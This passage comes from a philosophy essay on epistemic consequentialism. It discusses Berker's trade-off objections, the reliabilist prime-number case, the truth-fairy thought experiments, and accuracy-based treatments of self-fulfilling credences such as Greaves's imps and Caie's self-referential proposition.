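*Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* argues instead that if Bruce is unjustified, the likely reason is that a two-in-three chance of truth is too low. Suppose you give 1,000 people a medical test that is right 99% of the time, and you believe every result. At least one of your beliefs is almost certainly false, but you don't abandon them all. The objection to Bruce's beliefs is therefore about how much risk a theory tolerates, and a veritist can meet it by raising W, which raises the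 threshold for belief.

Berker anticipates a similar comparison, with an author who believes every claim in her book but admits in the preface that some of them are probably false. He thinks the cases differ, because the author has only inductive evidence that she has made a mistake, whereas the propositions in a paradox contradict one another. He also presents a dilemma for anyone who defends Bruce. Inconsistent propositions entail everything, so either Bruce could justify any belief by deduction, or deduction from justified beliefs doesn't always give justified beliefs.

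A veritist with a threshold below 1 has to accept the second option. If the threshold is 0.75 and you have a credence of 0.8 in each of two unrelated propositions, you should believe both, but your credence that both are true is only 0.64. Some philosophers will find this intolerable, but their objection is to thresholds and does not depend on the separateness of propositions.

### The daisy

Berker's other example more plausibly involves a sacrifice. A man pulls the petals off a daisy and comes to believe that she loves him. He is bad at forming beliefs about the world but superb at introspection, and he can't form a belief about the world without also forming beliefs about that belief. He believes that he believes she loves him, that he formed this belief by picking petals, and that he did so on a sunny Saturday afternoon. He also has beliefs about each of those beliefs, up to a fourth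 level. If each belief brings n others at the next level, he gains n + n² + n³ true beliefs. With n = 2 he gains 14, so even if the belief about her is false and subtracts 3 from his total, he is 11 ahead. With n = 3 he gains 39.

He gains all these truths at the same moment, so Foley's "now" doesn't exclude them. To show that the restriction to constitution doesn't exclude them either, Berker relies on the view that a belief about one of your own beliefs partly consists of the belief it is about. Many philosophers reject this view and think that the lower belief causes the higher one. But even they should agree that having a *true* belief that you believe she loves you consists partly in believing that she loves you, because otherwise the higher belief would be false. This reasoning covers the second level. To extend it to the higher levels, Berker changes the example so that the man's beliefs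 are about what he truly believes.

Unlike Bruce, this man can't have the gains without the belief that produces them. But Anil Gupta pointed out a gap in the example to Berker. If the man believed that she doesn't love him, he might be more likely to be right and would have just as many true beliefs about his own mind. A theory that requires him to do the best he can would then recommend that belief instead. Berker closes the gap by stipulating that only the belief that she loves him causes the others.

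The example is now very artificial, and its truths are rather trivial. Goldman and William Alston had already limited veritism to truths that are interesting or important to us. Berker replies that important truths can conflict too, as the scientist's case shows. But the scientist's gains are later effects of her belief, so a theory that counted only important truths she holds now, and not those her belief merely causes, would avoid both cases. Berker could offer another example, of a psychologist who studies his own introspection. Berker would also ask why anyone would choose a framework known for trade-offs and then work so hard to get rid of them. That question is harder for someone who adopted the restrictions only to escape his examples than for someone who, like Joyce and Weatherson, had other reasons for them.

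Michael Smith suggested another restriction to Berker: a true belief in p could have value only relative to p. This changes nothing, because the man's goals about love and about his own mind would still compete. Berker compares this to the case of someone who must either let one person be tortured to death or let a huge number of people get paper cuts. Saying torture is bad relative to torture and paper cuts are bad relative to paper cuts doesn't tell that person how to choose. Berker has a separate case about prime numbers for reliabilism, which evaluates processes.

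### Goods other than truth

Berker argues that a theory can't escape his objection to veritism by adding other final goods, such as understanding or coherence. If the theory still counts true belief as a final good, his cases still apply, unless a loss of some other good always happens to cancel the gain in truth. He calls that possibility "mind-bogglingly convenient". An act-utilitarian would be in the same position if she added dignity to her list of goods and claimed that, whenever one person's pain would bring pleasure to many, the many would lose enough dignity to offset the gain.

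A theory can also treat coherent systems of belief, rather than true beliefs, as the only things good for their own sake. The scientist's new faith fits badly with her other opinions about religion, but her research makes her scientific opinions fit together much better. The man with the daisy loses a little coherence in his beliefs about love but gains a tightly connected set of beliefs about his own mind. Berker thinks similar trade-offs will arise if a theory values knowledge or understanding instead, because a person can have either on one subject while lacking it on another.

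Berker admits that two kinds of veritist theory escape his objection. On the first, a belief promotes truth only by being true itself, so every true belief is justified and every false one is unjustified. This conflicts with the case of the misprinted timetable. The second evaluates complete systems of belief but not single beliefs, and Berker dismisses it because it gives up on the question "What should I believe?" But philosophers who defend the arguments for coherent credences already do roughly this. They compare whole sets of credences and find fault with a set without saying which credence in it is to blame.

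### A change of diagnosis

By the time he wrote *The Rejection of Epistemic Consequentialism* (2013), Berker no longer thought, as he had in his earlier paper, that separateness was the whole problem. He changed his mind because of a case in which a belief helps to make itself true.

Jane is a chess master with a disease that is nearly always fatal. Unknown to her, she has a 90% chance of recovering if she believes she will recover and a 10% chance if she doesn't. With R = 1 and W = 3, the expected value of believing is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. This calculation involves no other proposition, so a theory could fully respect the separateness of propositions and still imply that her belief is justified. Berker insists that the boost to her chances doesn't justify it. If Jane instead believed that she wouldn't recover, she would have a 90% chance of being right, so that belief is also worth 0.6. The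 theory therefore assigns the same value to two opposite beliefs, regardless of what her doctors told her.

Berker now blamed the idea that a belief is justified by what it promotes, whether that is truth about other things or its own truth. He argued that epistemic consequentialism bases justification on later results, whereas justification depends on responding properly to one's situation. He proposed using a trade-off case against any theory that ignores the separateness of propositions, and a case like Jane's against any theory that respects it.

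The new diagnosis covers more cases but is less definite. In 2015 Berker wrote that he was still struggling to characterise the general flaw. *Are There Any Epistemic Consequentialists?* (2020) proposes an account of that flaw, then argues that most of the philosophers he accuses instead hold epistemic instrumentalism, which doesn't have it. In *A Defence of Epistemic Consequentialism*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn (2014) object that looking forward and looking back are compatible, since reliabilists look forward when they judge a process and back when they ask which process produced a belief.

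Some self-fulfilling beliefs also seem reasonable. In *How to Overstretch the Ethics-Epistemology Analogy*, Piller (2016) gives the example of planning to go to London tomorrow and believing that he will be there. He thinks this belief is justified partly because it helps to make itself true, since he wouldn't really be planning the trip if he didn't think he would go. He doesn't think the same justification is available to someone who has a deadly virus and believes she will recover, if nothing in her view of the world suggests that confidence kills viruses. The difference seems to be whether the believer has good reason to expect her belief to come true. If so, the problem in Jane's case is that she doesn't know about the connection, and Berker would need a different example to show that promoting truth is never relevant.

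### Are propositions like persons?

Piller also attacks the original comparison with ethics. One reason to treat people as individuals is that we may owe a justification to each person our actions affect. The healthy patient whose organs would save five others can object to the operation, but a proposition can't object to anything, and nobody owes it consideration. If you promise to read a friend's paper, you ought to think about its ideas, but you owe this to your friend, not to the ideas. Piller concedes that Berker's principle doesn't require obligations to propositions. Without such obligations, though, the ethical principle gives little reason to accept the epistemic one.

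He finds two places where the comparison fails. The separateness of persons limits how far we can add up small benefits to many people, but it still allows us to compare one person's loss with another's gain. For example, you ought to stop for someone who has collapsed in the street even if it makes you late. By contrast, no scientific insight, however great, could justify giving up your belief that there is milk in the fridge. Trading one belief for one better belief is just as bad as trading it for a thousand, so epistemic trade-offs can't be wrong because they add up benefits.

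The comparison also fails when only one person is involved. Paying for a new heating system now to save a little on every later bill makes sense because the same person pays and benefits. Nothing similar seems to justify ignoring one piece of evidence to gain access to several others. Ethics rules out some trade-offs, while the theory of justified belief apparently rules out all of them, and Piller concludes that the two prohibitions have different sources.

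His own explanation is that to believe something is to take it to be true. The grant may make it useful for the scientist to believe that God exists, but it has no bearing on whether that is true, so it can't give the scientist the right kind of reason to believe it. Actions are different, and often involve trade-offs between truths. If you keep repeating a long number to remember it, you will miss what a friend is telling you, so you have to decide which you would rather know.

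This explains well why the scientist can't simply decide to believe, but it explains less about what would be wrong with her belief if she acquired it indirectly. She could go to services, listen to religious radio and surround herself with enthusiastic believers until she was sincerely convinced. She would then take it to be true that God exists, but we would still think her unjustified. To explain why, Piller needs a claim about how we should assess beliefs as well as one about what believing is. He says that truth is a non-negotiable part of any assessment of beliefs, and he thinks consequentialists can agree. But consequentialists would then have to explain why a belief's own truth counts in the assessment and the truths it leads to don't.

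### Two forecasters

Joyce and Weatherson go further and argue that the separateness of propositions is false. Bojan, a weather forecaster, thinks his evidence about next week is patchy. He follows a theory by Glenn Shafer on which credences in a proposition and its negation needn't add up to 1, and has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain and 0.4 that it won't. His colleague Ankita tells him to move both to 0.5. Whatever the weather does, one of his current credences is off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, for an average Brier penalty of (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26. If he moved both to 0.5, each would be off by 0.5, and the average penalty would be 0.25.

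Bojan replies that, whether or not it rains, the move would make one of his credences less accurate for the sake of the total, which the separateness of propositions forbids. He adds that, for all Ankita knows, one of his credences may be exactly what the evidence supports. Joyce and Weatherson think these would be good replies if Berker were right. Since they think Ankita's advice is plainly sound, they conclude that Berker is wrong. They also suspect that every argument for coherent credences relies on features of the whole set, and that anyone who accepts Berker's principle must therefore give up the laws of probability as rules for credences.

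A proposition and its negation arguably amount to a single question, but coherence also links propositions that differ more. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and only 0.5 that it will rain *or* the home team will win. These credences are incoherent, because the second proposition is true whenever the first is. Moving both to 0.55 lowers the total penalty in every case. If it rains, the penalty falls from 0.41 to 0.405, even though the credence in rain is now less accurate.

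Berker could accept the advice in both cases but reject the reason for it. He cites with approval John Broome's view that rationality forbids certain combinations of attitudes, such as believing something and its negation, whether or not avoiding them does any good. A similar ban on incoherent credences would require Bojan to change his mind without weighing gains against losses. Berker's principle concerns benefits to other beliefs and doesn't require judging each belief as if the others didn't exist. So Joyce and Weatherson's example refutes the principle only if accuracy explains why incoherence is irrational. If Berker rejects that explanation, he has to treat the ban as basic or justify it some other way.

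Even if accuracy is the explanation, Bojan's position differs from the scientist's. Joyce and Weatherson say it makes no difference that he can't tell which of his credences will become less accurate, since harming an unidentified person for the greater good is as wrong as harming an identified one. But the scientist would be adopting a belief despite good evidence that it is false, while Bojan has no evidence about which credence the move will make worse. His gain also comes from the new credences themselves, not from their effects.

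## Does reliabilism escape by judging processes instead of single beliefs?

Process reliabilism holds that whether a belief is justified depends on how often the type of process that produced it yields truths. People who talk themselves into a belief because it would be useful are usually wrong, so a reliabilist can object to the grant-seeking scientist's belief regardless of what she goes on to discover.

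The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* explains a difficulty Goldman saw in earlier theories of justification. Defining a justified belief as one based on good reasons or solid evidence leaves open what makes reasons good or evidence solid, and definitions that avoid such words tend to fit the examples badly. Goldman thought the definitions failed because they ignored what causes a belief. For example, a woman who sees a blue jay in her garden has excellent grounds for thinking there is an animal in it. But if she believes this only because a notorious liar told her so, her belief is unjustified.

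A process, in Goldman's sense, takes mental states as inputs and produces beliefs as outputs. A belief-independent process, such as seeing, has no beliefs among its inputs. A belief-dependent process, such as inference, has at least some. Berker restates Goldman's two standards for them:

- A belief-independent type of process is *reliable* if a high enough share of its output beliefs tend to be true.
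- A belief-dependent type of process is *conditionally reliable* if a high enough share of its output beliefs tend to be true when all its input beliefs are true.

The theory then has three clauses:

1. A belief is justified if it results immediately from a belief-independent process of a reliable type.
2. A belief is justified if it results immediately from a belief-dependent process of a conditionally reliable type, and the beliefs that went into the process are themselves justified.
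3. No other belief is justified.

Suppose someone sees three coats on one hook and four on another, and concludes that there are seven. The first clause justifies her beliefs about the two hooks, and the second justifies her total. If she had only guessed how many coats were on the second hook, her addition would have been just as good, but her total would have been unjustified. The standard for addition has to be conditional because correct addition can still give a wrong total when the figures are wrong.

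Firth called theories like this a form of rule utilitarianism in 1981. Berker's more exact label is "satisficing hedonistic rule-utilitarianism", with true belief in place of pleasure. The theory is satisficing because a process only has to be good enough. It also grades processes by the proportion of their beliefs that are true, not by total value. A process that yields 9 truths in 10 beliefs therefore gets a better grade than one that yields 800 in 1,000, although with R = 1 and W = 3 the first produces a total value of 6 and the second 200.

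### Why the scientist is not a counterexample

Unlike a rule utilitarian, who counts everything that follows from people's acceptance of a rule, a reliabilist counts only what a process yields immediately, so the grant doesn't matter. The scientist's discoveries come from her experiments, so they count in favor of the processes she uses in the laboratory, not the one that led her to believe in God. Making such grants common wouldn't help her either, because the process would still immediately yield beliefs about God that go against the evidence. Berker accepts all this and says he never offered the case as an objection to reliabilism.

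He had complained in 2013, though, that the restriction to immediate results was arbitrary. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn answer with an example. You spot a book on a shelf that you have been looking for, read it, and learn a lot from it. Nobody would cite what you learned as evidence that you are good at spotting books. This reply seems right, because if the truths in the book counted in favour of your eyesight as well as your reading, they would count twice, and you could no longer tell from the grades what each process is good at.

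### The man who thinks no number is prime

Berker's real case against reliabilism involves no later effects at all. A prime number is a number above 1 that can be divided only by 1 and itself. Whenever a certain man considers whether a number is prime, he comes to believe that it isn't. He is right about 25 and 604, and wrong about 7. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, so he is right more and more often as the range widens:

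| Numbers he considers, each equally often | Share of his beliefs that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 70% |
| Three-digit numbers | 84% (wrong on 143 of 900) |
| Numbers of up to 30 digits | about 98.5% |
| Numbers of up to 44 digits | about 99% |

A reliabilist can require a process to yield a higher share of truths, but then Berker can use longer numbers, just as he could use a longer paradox against a higher W. Only requiring perfect reliability would exclude every version of the case. So reliabilists seem to have to accept that the man is justified in believing that 7 isn't prime, which Berker finds crazy.

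In the general case Berker describes, a process produces beliefs about a range of propositions. It is always wrong about a few of them and always right about the many others. Because it deals with each proposition roughly equally often, it is very reliable overall. Berker holds that its success with the many does nothing to justify its beliefs about the few. If he is right, reliabilism also violates the separateness of propositions, because it still allows trade-offs between propositions within a single process.

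### Goldman's replies

In *Reliabilism, Veritism, and Epistemic Consequentialism* (2015), Goldman responded that Berker had misconstrued the theory. He argued, among other things, that people who formed beliefs this way would mostly think about small numbers, many of which are prime. Berker answers by stipulating that the process works only on numbers of three to thirty digits. This is still odd if the man is equally likely to consider any number in that range, because about nine in ten of the numbers he considers will have thirty digits, and he will practically never think about 101. But the case doesn't depend on that assumption. If he considered numbers of each length equally often, he would still be right about 96% of the time.

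Goldman also distinguishes processes, which are built into the mind, from methods, which people learn. Always answering "not prime" sounds like a learned rule of thumb. When a belief rests on a method, Goldman adds the condition that the person acquired the method in a suitable way. Berker replies by imagining someone born with the habit. A reliabilist might object that no real person is born with it, and that Goldman measures reliability in the actual world. Berker answers that we can ask how reliable a process would be in our world even if nobody here has it. He thinks a theory would be worse if it couldn't assess the beliefs of an unfamiliar mind.

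Goldman's third reply is the most promising. In 1979 he had suggested that only "content-neutral" types of process should count. He wanted to exclude types such as believing whatever the Pope asserts, which would be perfectly reliable if the Pope happened to be infallible. A process that deals only with primes seems to fall to the same restriction. Berker considers three things that "content-neutral" could mean:

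- *The process accepts inputs with any content.* This disqualifies sight and hearing, which Goldman plainly wants to keep. It also puts no limit on outputs, so it doesn't exclude the habit about primes.
- *The process accepts inputs and gives outputs with any content.* This excludes the habit, but hardly anything except deduction survives.
- *The process handles many different contents.* This is Goldman's own later wording, and it is more plausible. But Berker can satisfy it by adding to the many. Suppose the same innate mechanism also gives the man true beliefs about faces, melodies and the weather. His belief that 101 isn't prime looks no better than before.

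One could object to this last move by saying that a mechanism for recognising faces and a habit of rejecting primes are two separate processes given one name. That may well be true, but a reliabilist who makes this objection needs a principle for counting processes.

Goldman also suggests that people judge a belief by checking whether it came from a process on a mental list of approved ones, and that the belief-forming habit in question isn't on anyone's list. Berker replies that this describes how people decide which beliefs to call justified, while the dispute is over what makes beliefs justified.

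### Which process did he use?

The lack of such a principle is a well-known problem for reliabilism, called the generality problem. Suppose you glance out of your bedroom window and believe that it is raining. The process that produced your belief could be accurately described as vision, glancing, or glancing through a bedroom window. Each of these types has its own proportion of true outputs, so we can't use reliabilism to judge your belief until we pick one. The man with the primes could likewise be described as guessing, answering arithmetic questions without checking, or rejecting three-digit primes.

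Andersen and Kappel (2020), in *Process Reliabilism, Prime Numbers and the Generality Problem*, argue that Berker's case is only an instance of this old difficulty. They compare the habit about primes to the habit of believing, of every living thing you meet in the streets of London, that it isn't a crocodile. This belief is almost always true, but only because London has so few crocodiles. If half the passers-by were crocodiles, half the beliefs would be false. Competent deduction, by contrast, does well whether most of the arguments you assess are valid or invalid. Andersen and Kappel conclude that reliabilists need not count either habit as reliable.

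This test captures the important fact that the man's answer never varies with the number, but it excludes too much. "Accepting the reports of others" is on Goldman's own list of processes, and how well it works depends on how many of them are liars. Berker agrees that nobody has solved the generality problem, but he doesn't want to rely on it, because it affects only reliabilism and he is arguing against every consequentialist theory. He has also argued that he can build a case with the same structure however broadly or narrowly reliabilists define the relevant process.

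### Perhaps the man is justified

Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn argue, more boldly, that the man's belief that 7 isn't prime is justified. They first point out that Berker hasn't shown which process the man uses. It might be a general faculty for arithmetic that goes wrong only over primes, and then we couldn't judge its reliability from the rarity of primes. But in defending the belief, they grant Berker his narrow process and the assumption that the man is as likely to consider one number as another.

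They look for something that could make the belief unjustified and find nothing. The belief is false, but someone who trusts a misprinted timetable can also be justified in a false belief. The process is very simple, but the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has spent his career finding simple rules of thumb that work extremely well. The process succeeds only because of a statistical fact, but the rarity of car theft where you live can justify you in thinking that nobody stole your car last night. If the man also knows that 7 is divisible only by 1 and itself, and that this is what "prime" means, he isn't justified, because he has a reason to give the belief up. A veritist can explain that too, since people who heed such reasons make fewer mistakes.

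In a later article, *Is Reliabilism a Form of Consequentialism?*, Dunn and Ahlstrom-Vij explain that their verdict sounds strange because we find it hard to imagine a mind with a separate process for primes, and harder still to imagine someone as likely to wonder about 73,046,482,192,753 as about 53.

The car example differs from Berker's case because the car's owner knows that theft is rare, while Berker's man may have no idea that primes are. Reliabilists don't require people to know that their processes are reliable, and many philosophers reject the theory for that reason alone. But suppose the man learns that 98.5% of the numbers in his range aren't prime, can't test a particular thirty-digit number, and infers that it isn't prime. He will still be wrong about every prime and right about everything else, but his belief seems reasonable, or at least no worse than the belief that a lottery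 ticket will lose. If so, the structure of Berker's case doesn't by itself make a belief unjustified. The original case may seem convincing because the man is ignorant and because we can easily check 7 in our heads.

Some philosophers deny that anyone is justified in believing that a lottery ticket will lose, and they can agree with Berker here. But they object to belief based on statistics alone, and that objection doesn't depend on any comparison between epistemology and utilitarianism.

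### If truth is the point, why obey the process?

Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn have since turned against reliabilism because it imposes side-constraints, the same feature that protects it from the trade-off objection. In ethics, a side-constraint is a limit on what you may do even when doing it would have the best results. Reliabilism similarly treats a guess as unjustified however many truths it would lead to. Philosophers dispute whether a theory with such limits still counts as consequentialist.

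*Why no true Reliabilist should endorse Reliabilism* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn 2020) uses climate change as its central example. Many people on both sides of the issue believe whatever fits their political loyalties. This process is unreliable, because different loyalties lead to beliefs that contradict each other, so most of them can't be true. Yet it has led one side to the truth. Research on science communication suggests that it could lead the other side there too, if the message appealed to their values or came from someone they saw as one of their own. It may be the only practical way to convince them, since people who tried to work through the evidence for themselves would often get it wrong. But by reliabilist standards, a person persuaded this way would hold an unjustified belief, and Goldman himself describes justification in terms of what a believer is permitted to do. So reliabilists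 seem to have to say that she shouldn't believe the truth in what may be the only practical way open to her.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn think people are drawn to reliabilism by the idea that true belief is good and worth promoting. A reliabilist moved by this idea can keep the side-constraints, but then she must explain why a mere means to truth should stop her from promoting truth. They call keeping the constraints "justification fetishism", much as critics accuse rule utilitarianism of rule worship. Or she can drop the constraints, which means giving up reliabilism. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn recommend dropping them and adopting an epistemic utilitarianism, which accepts the trade-offs.

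A reliabilist could resist by loosening the link between justification and what people should believe. Calling a belief unjustified would then mean that someone formed it in a defective way, and would leave open whether she, or those who persuaded her, did well on balance. This avoids the clash but removes much of the reason to care whether a belief is justified. A reliabilist could instead argue that reliabilism fits our judgments about cases better than its rivals do. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn reply that it doesn't, and a reliabilist who has just had to defend the man with the primes will find it hard to disagree.

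### Fairies

The same tension affects other indirect theories, including those that judge beliefs by rules. One of Goldman's later formulations, from 1986, approves a system of rules if the processes they permit would together yield a high enough share of truths. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn point out that one of those processes could be a bad one. If a person forms 900 beliefs by sight, 95% of them true, and 100 by wishful thinking, 30% of them true, then 885 of her 1,000 beliefs are true. That share, 88.5%, could be high enough for the system to be approved, including the rules that permit wishful thinking.

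In *The Truth Fairy and the Indirect Epistemic Consequentialist* (2020), Elstein and Jenkins test indirect theories with a fanciful version of the grant case. A powerful fairy offers you a great many true beliefs if you will accept one proposition for which you have no evidence either way. In a harsher version by Jochen Briesen, quoted in Andersen and Kappel's *Epistemic Consequentialism as a Metatheory of Inquiry* (2024), you must believe that Lake Constance is full of milk, and in return all your other beliefs will be true. A direct theory that tells you to believe whatever maximises expected epistemic value implies that you should take such offers. Elstein and Jenkins think this undermines direct theories, and they find an indirect one more promising.

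Andow's *Epistemic Consequentialism, Truth Fairies and Worse Fairies* (2017) sets out such a theory. You may form a belief if it is allowed by the set of rules that would maximise expected epistemic value if you made them second nature. A rule of believing things because fairies offer rewards for it would do no good in a world without fairies, so the theory forbids believing for that reason. The theory might allow it, though, if fairies were common. Elstein and Jenkins answer that people like us can't accept a proposition that we see no reason to think true, and that retraining ourselves to do it would do too much harm. Andow isn't convinced, because the harm would have to consist of lost truths or something similar, and the fairy can always offer enough truths to make up for it.

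Andow then introduces the Worse Fairy, who rewards you for internalising a set of rules, however silly. She might ask you to trust people according to the colour of their shoes, to form no beliefs about your own personality on Tuesdays, or to adjust your credence in a proposition if it can be put into iambic pentameter. Her reward means that adopting these rules would maximise epistemic value, so the indirect theory permits you to adopt them. The burden of retraining does not block this result, since Andow sees no reason why learning a silly rule should be especially burdensome.

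This leaves the indirect consequentialist with a dilemma. She can find a new way to handle the Worse Fairy, but the two fairies raise the same problem, so a separate solution for each looks ad hoc. Or she can accept that it is fine to adopt the silly rules, but then she could have accepted the Truth Fairy's offer at the start and would not have needed an indirect theory.

She might try to make the second option easier to accept by saying that adopting a rule is an action, and that nearly everyone allows trade-offs between truths in choosing actions. But on her theory, the rules also determine which beliefs are permissible, so if the silly rules are the best ones, she is permitted to believe a stranger because he is wearing brown shoes.

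Reliabilism proper does better here, again because it counts only the beliefs a process immediately produces. Judging people by their shoes immediately produces beliefs about whether to trust them, and the fairy's gifts come later. Andow (2023) gets around this in *Epistemic deontology, epistemic trade-offs, and Kant's formula of humanity* by describing a case in which the reward lies in the immediate outputs. Fairies exist, though nobody knows it, and they come into being only in the homes of children who believe that a fairy caused every sparkle they see and every tinkle they hear. In those homes, fairies soon cause most of the sparkles and tinkles. A girl called Hope starts forming beliefs this way on a whim, against all the evidence, and most of her beliefs about sparkles turn out true.

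A reliabilist can still call Hope unjustified by measuring reliability in normal circumstances, where there are no fairies. Andow objects that it would then be wrong to form beliefs as she does only because fairies happen to be rare. Reliabilists can accept that, since they already think that eyesight justifies beliefs only because the world is mostly as it looks. But if they value reliable processes for the truths they bring, they would find it harder to explain why Hope's process should be judged by how it would perform in other people's homes rather than in her own.

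## What should you believe when your believing changes the facts?

Hope's belief in fairies brings the fairies into existence, and the chess master Jane's confidence makes her recovery more likely. A belief can also make itself less likely to be true. In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Carr mentions a television comedy in which an out-of-work actor auditions for the part of a frightened prisoner. He is more likely to get the part if he thinks he won't, because his fear will then be real.

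The accuracy arguments for coherence and conditionalization assume that your credences don't change the facts. Under that assumption, the credences that fit the world best are also the ones that would leave you most accurate if you adopted them. The two can differ when adopting a credence changes the world.

### Greaves's five cases

In 2013 Hilary Greaves tested the accuracy programme on five cases of this kind. In each, x is the person's credence in the main proposition.

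- *Promotion.* Alice's insecure boss prefers people who lack confidence, and she is useless at pretending. If her credence that he will promote her is x, the chance that he will is 1 − x.
- *Leap.* Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will succeed is x, his chance of success is also x.
- *Arrogance.* Dave wonders whether he is arrogant, and thinks that arrogant people rarely suspect it. Given that he ends up with a credence of x that he is arrogant, he puts the probability at 1 − x. His credence is a sign of his character but has no effect on it.
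- *Embezzlement.* Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague stole money. She has also read some files that he may have scrambled beforehand. He is good at predicting her opinions, and the more confident he expected her to be of his guilt, the likelier he is to have scrambled them.
- *Imps.* Emily sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play in a minute with a chance of 1 − x/2.

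What someone who wanted only accuracy would do in these cases depends on the decision theory she used. Evidential decision theory ranks options by how well you would expect things to go, given that you had chosen them. Causal decision theory ranks them by what they would bring about. Deliberational decision theory is a refinement of the causal theory. As you lean towards an option, you treat your own leaning as evidence and think again, until you reach a choice that still looks best. With the Brier score as the measure, the three theories recommend these credences in the main proposition:

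| Case | Evidential | Causal | Deliberational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leap | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Arrogance | 0.5 | Whatever Dave started with | 0.5 |
| Embezzlement | 0, if the files contain enough claims | 1 | 1 |
| Imps | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Promotion, Alice's expected penalty is (1 − x)³ + x³, which is lowest at 0.5. In Leap, Bob's is x(1 − x), which is zero if he is certain of either success or failure. Greaves thought Bob should be certain of one or the other, because only certainty guarantees a perfect match with the truth.

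Causal decision theory goes wrong in Arrogance. If Dave starts with a credence of 0.9 that he is arrogant, he expects 0.9 to be the most accurate credence, since changing it wouldn't change his character. Yet having that credence is evidence that he probably isn't arrogant. If he takes this evidence into account, as deliberational theory requires, he can settle only at 0.5.

Evidential decision theory gives the wrong answer in Embezzlement. Charlie would be glad to learn that she thought her colleague innocent, because that would suggest the files were sound. But the colleague has already scrambled them or left them alone, and ignoring her evidence now can't repair them. In Imps, Emily is also tempted to ignore her evidence, but her credence does affect what the children do, so the reason Charlie has for resisting doesn't apply to her. Joyce and Weatherson note that Imps is the only one of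 the five cases that troubles every form of consequentialism Greaves discusses.

### Emily's arithmetic

The child on the grass is there, so a credence of x in that proposition has a penalty of (1 − x)². Each summerhouse child comes out with a chance of 1 − x/2. The Brier score is strictly proper, so Emily does best to match that chance, for an expected penalty of (x/2)(1 − x/2) per child. With n children in the summerhouse, her total expected penalty is

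(1 − x)² + n(x/2)(1 − x/2).

For n = 10, Emily's expected penalty is 1 + 3x − 1.5x². This is 2.5 if she fully believes what she sees (x = 1) and 2.125 at x = 0.5. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her (x = 0), it is only 1, because she is completely wrong about that one child but completely right about the other ten.

The general formula can also be written as

1 + (n − 4)(2x − x²)/4.

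Since 2x − x² rises from 0 to 1 as x does, the credence that minimizes Emily's expected penalty depends on whether n is above or below 4. With three children in the summerhouse, she should believe what she sees. With four, every credence gives an expected penalty of 1, and with five or more she should deny that the child is there.

Greaves expected readers to feel torn about this case, but most will think that someone who denies that a child in plain view exists has made a serious mistake. The case is also harder to dismiss than Firth's, because Emily holds all eleven of her credences at once and Foley's "now" doesn't exclude any of them.

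### A proposition about your own credence

In the same year, Michael Caie used a similar dependence to attack the accuracy argument for coherence. Let L be the proposition that your credence in L is below 0.5. L is false if your credence in it is 0.5 or more, and true if your credence is lower. No credence in L is therefore fully accurate, and the smallest penalty is 0.25, for a credence of exactly 0.5.

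If your credence in L is 0.5, L is false and its negation is true. Coherence then requires a credence of 0.5 in the negation, for a total penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If you were instead certain of the negation and kept your credence of 0.5 in L, the penalty would be only 0.25, but your credences would be incoherent because they add up to 1.5. No coherent pair has a penalty this low, so Caie concluded that it can be rational to violate the laws of probability.

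The self-reference is not essential. In a variant from Carr, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that you will manage a handstand if and only if your credence that you will is at most 0.5. The most accurate credences are then 0.5 that you will succeed and 0 that you won't.

This is consistent with the theorem that every incoherent set of credences is dominated. Coherent credences of 0.25 in L and 0.75 in not-L dominate Caie's pair, since their penalty is 0.125 rather than 0.25 if L is false, and 1.125 rather than 1.25 if L is true. But these comparisons hold the truth of L fixed. Adopting the coherent credences would make you less accurate, because lowering your credence in L to 0.25 would make L true and raise your penalty from 0.25 to 1.125.

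### Counting every proposition

Joyce and Weatherson reply to Greaves that Emily's arithmetic leaves out nearly all the credences she is committed to. If she has coherent credences about eleven children, she is also committed to credences about combinations of them, such as the proposition that the first two summerhouse children will both come out. There are 2¹¹ = 2,048 complete descriptions of which children are outside, and every set of these descriptions corresponds to a proposition, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁸ propositions. Joyce and Weatherson think all of them should count.

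The bribe improves some of these credences. Emily's credence that the first two summerhouse children will come out rises from 0.25 to 1, and they do come out. Other credences get much worse, such as her credence that the child on the grass is there if and only if the first summerhouse child comes out. If Emily trusts her eyes, her credence in this proposition is 0.5, which is also its chance. If she takes the bribe, her credence falls to 0, even though the proposition is then certain to be true.

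Nobody could add up 2²⁰⁴⁸ penalties one at a time, but Joyce and Weatherson prove a shortcut. For coherent credences, the average penalty over all the propositions is a quarter of the summed penalty over the complete descriptions. The comparison then takes a few lines:

- If Emily trusts her eyes, she gives a credence of 1/1,024 to each of the 1,024 descriptions that include the child on the grass. One of these is true. Her sum is 1,023 × (1/1,024)² + (1,023/1,024)² = 1,023/1,024, or about 0.999, so her average penalty is just under 0.25.
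- If she takes the bribe, she is certain of the description in which the child on the grass is missing and the other ten are outside. She is completely wrong about that description and about the true one, to which she gives a credence of 0. Her sum is 2, so her average penalty is 0.5.

The bribe therefore slightly more than doubles her inaccuracy. An average of 0.5 is the worst that anyone with coherent credences can do. The result would be the same if the summerhouse held a thousand children, so the imps can't persuade Emily by offering more truths. Joyce and Weatherson extend the result to other proper scoring rules that meet some mild conditions, such as that a credence scores better the closer it is to the truth.

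They also have a reason for counting this way that doesn't involve imps. Ankita and Bojan forecast rain for each day of a week. Ankita is sure that one storm is coming, and gives it a 75% chance of arriving on Wednesday and a 25% chance on Thursday. Bojan gives every day a 0% chance. The storm arrives on Thursday. If we score each day separately, Bojan's penalty is 1 and Ankita's is 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125, so he wins, although only she knew a storm was coming. If we also score the proposition that it would rain on one of those two days, his penalty rises by 1 and hers stays the same.

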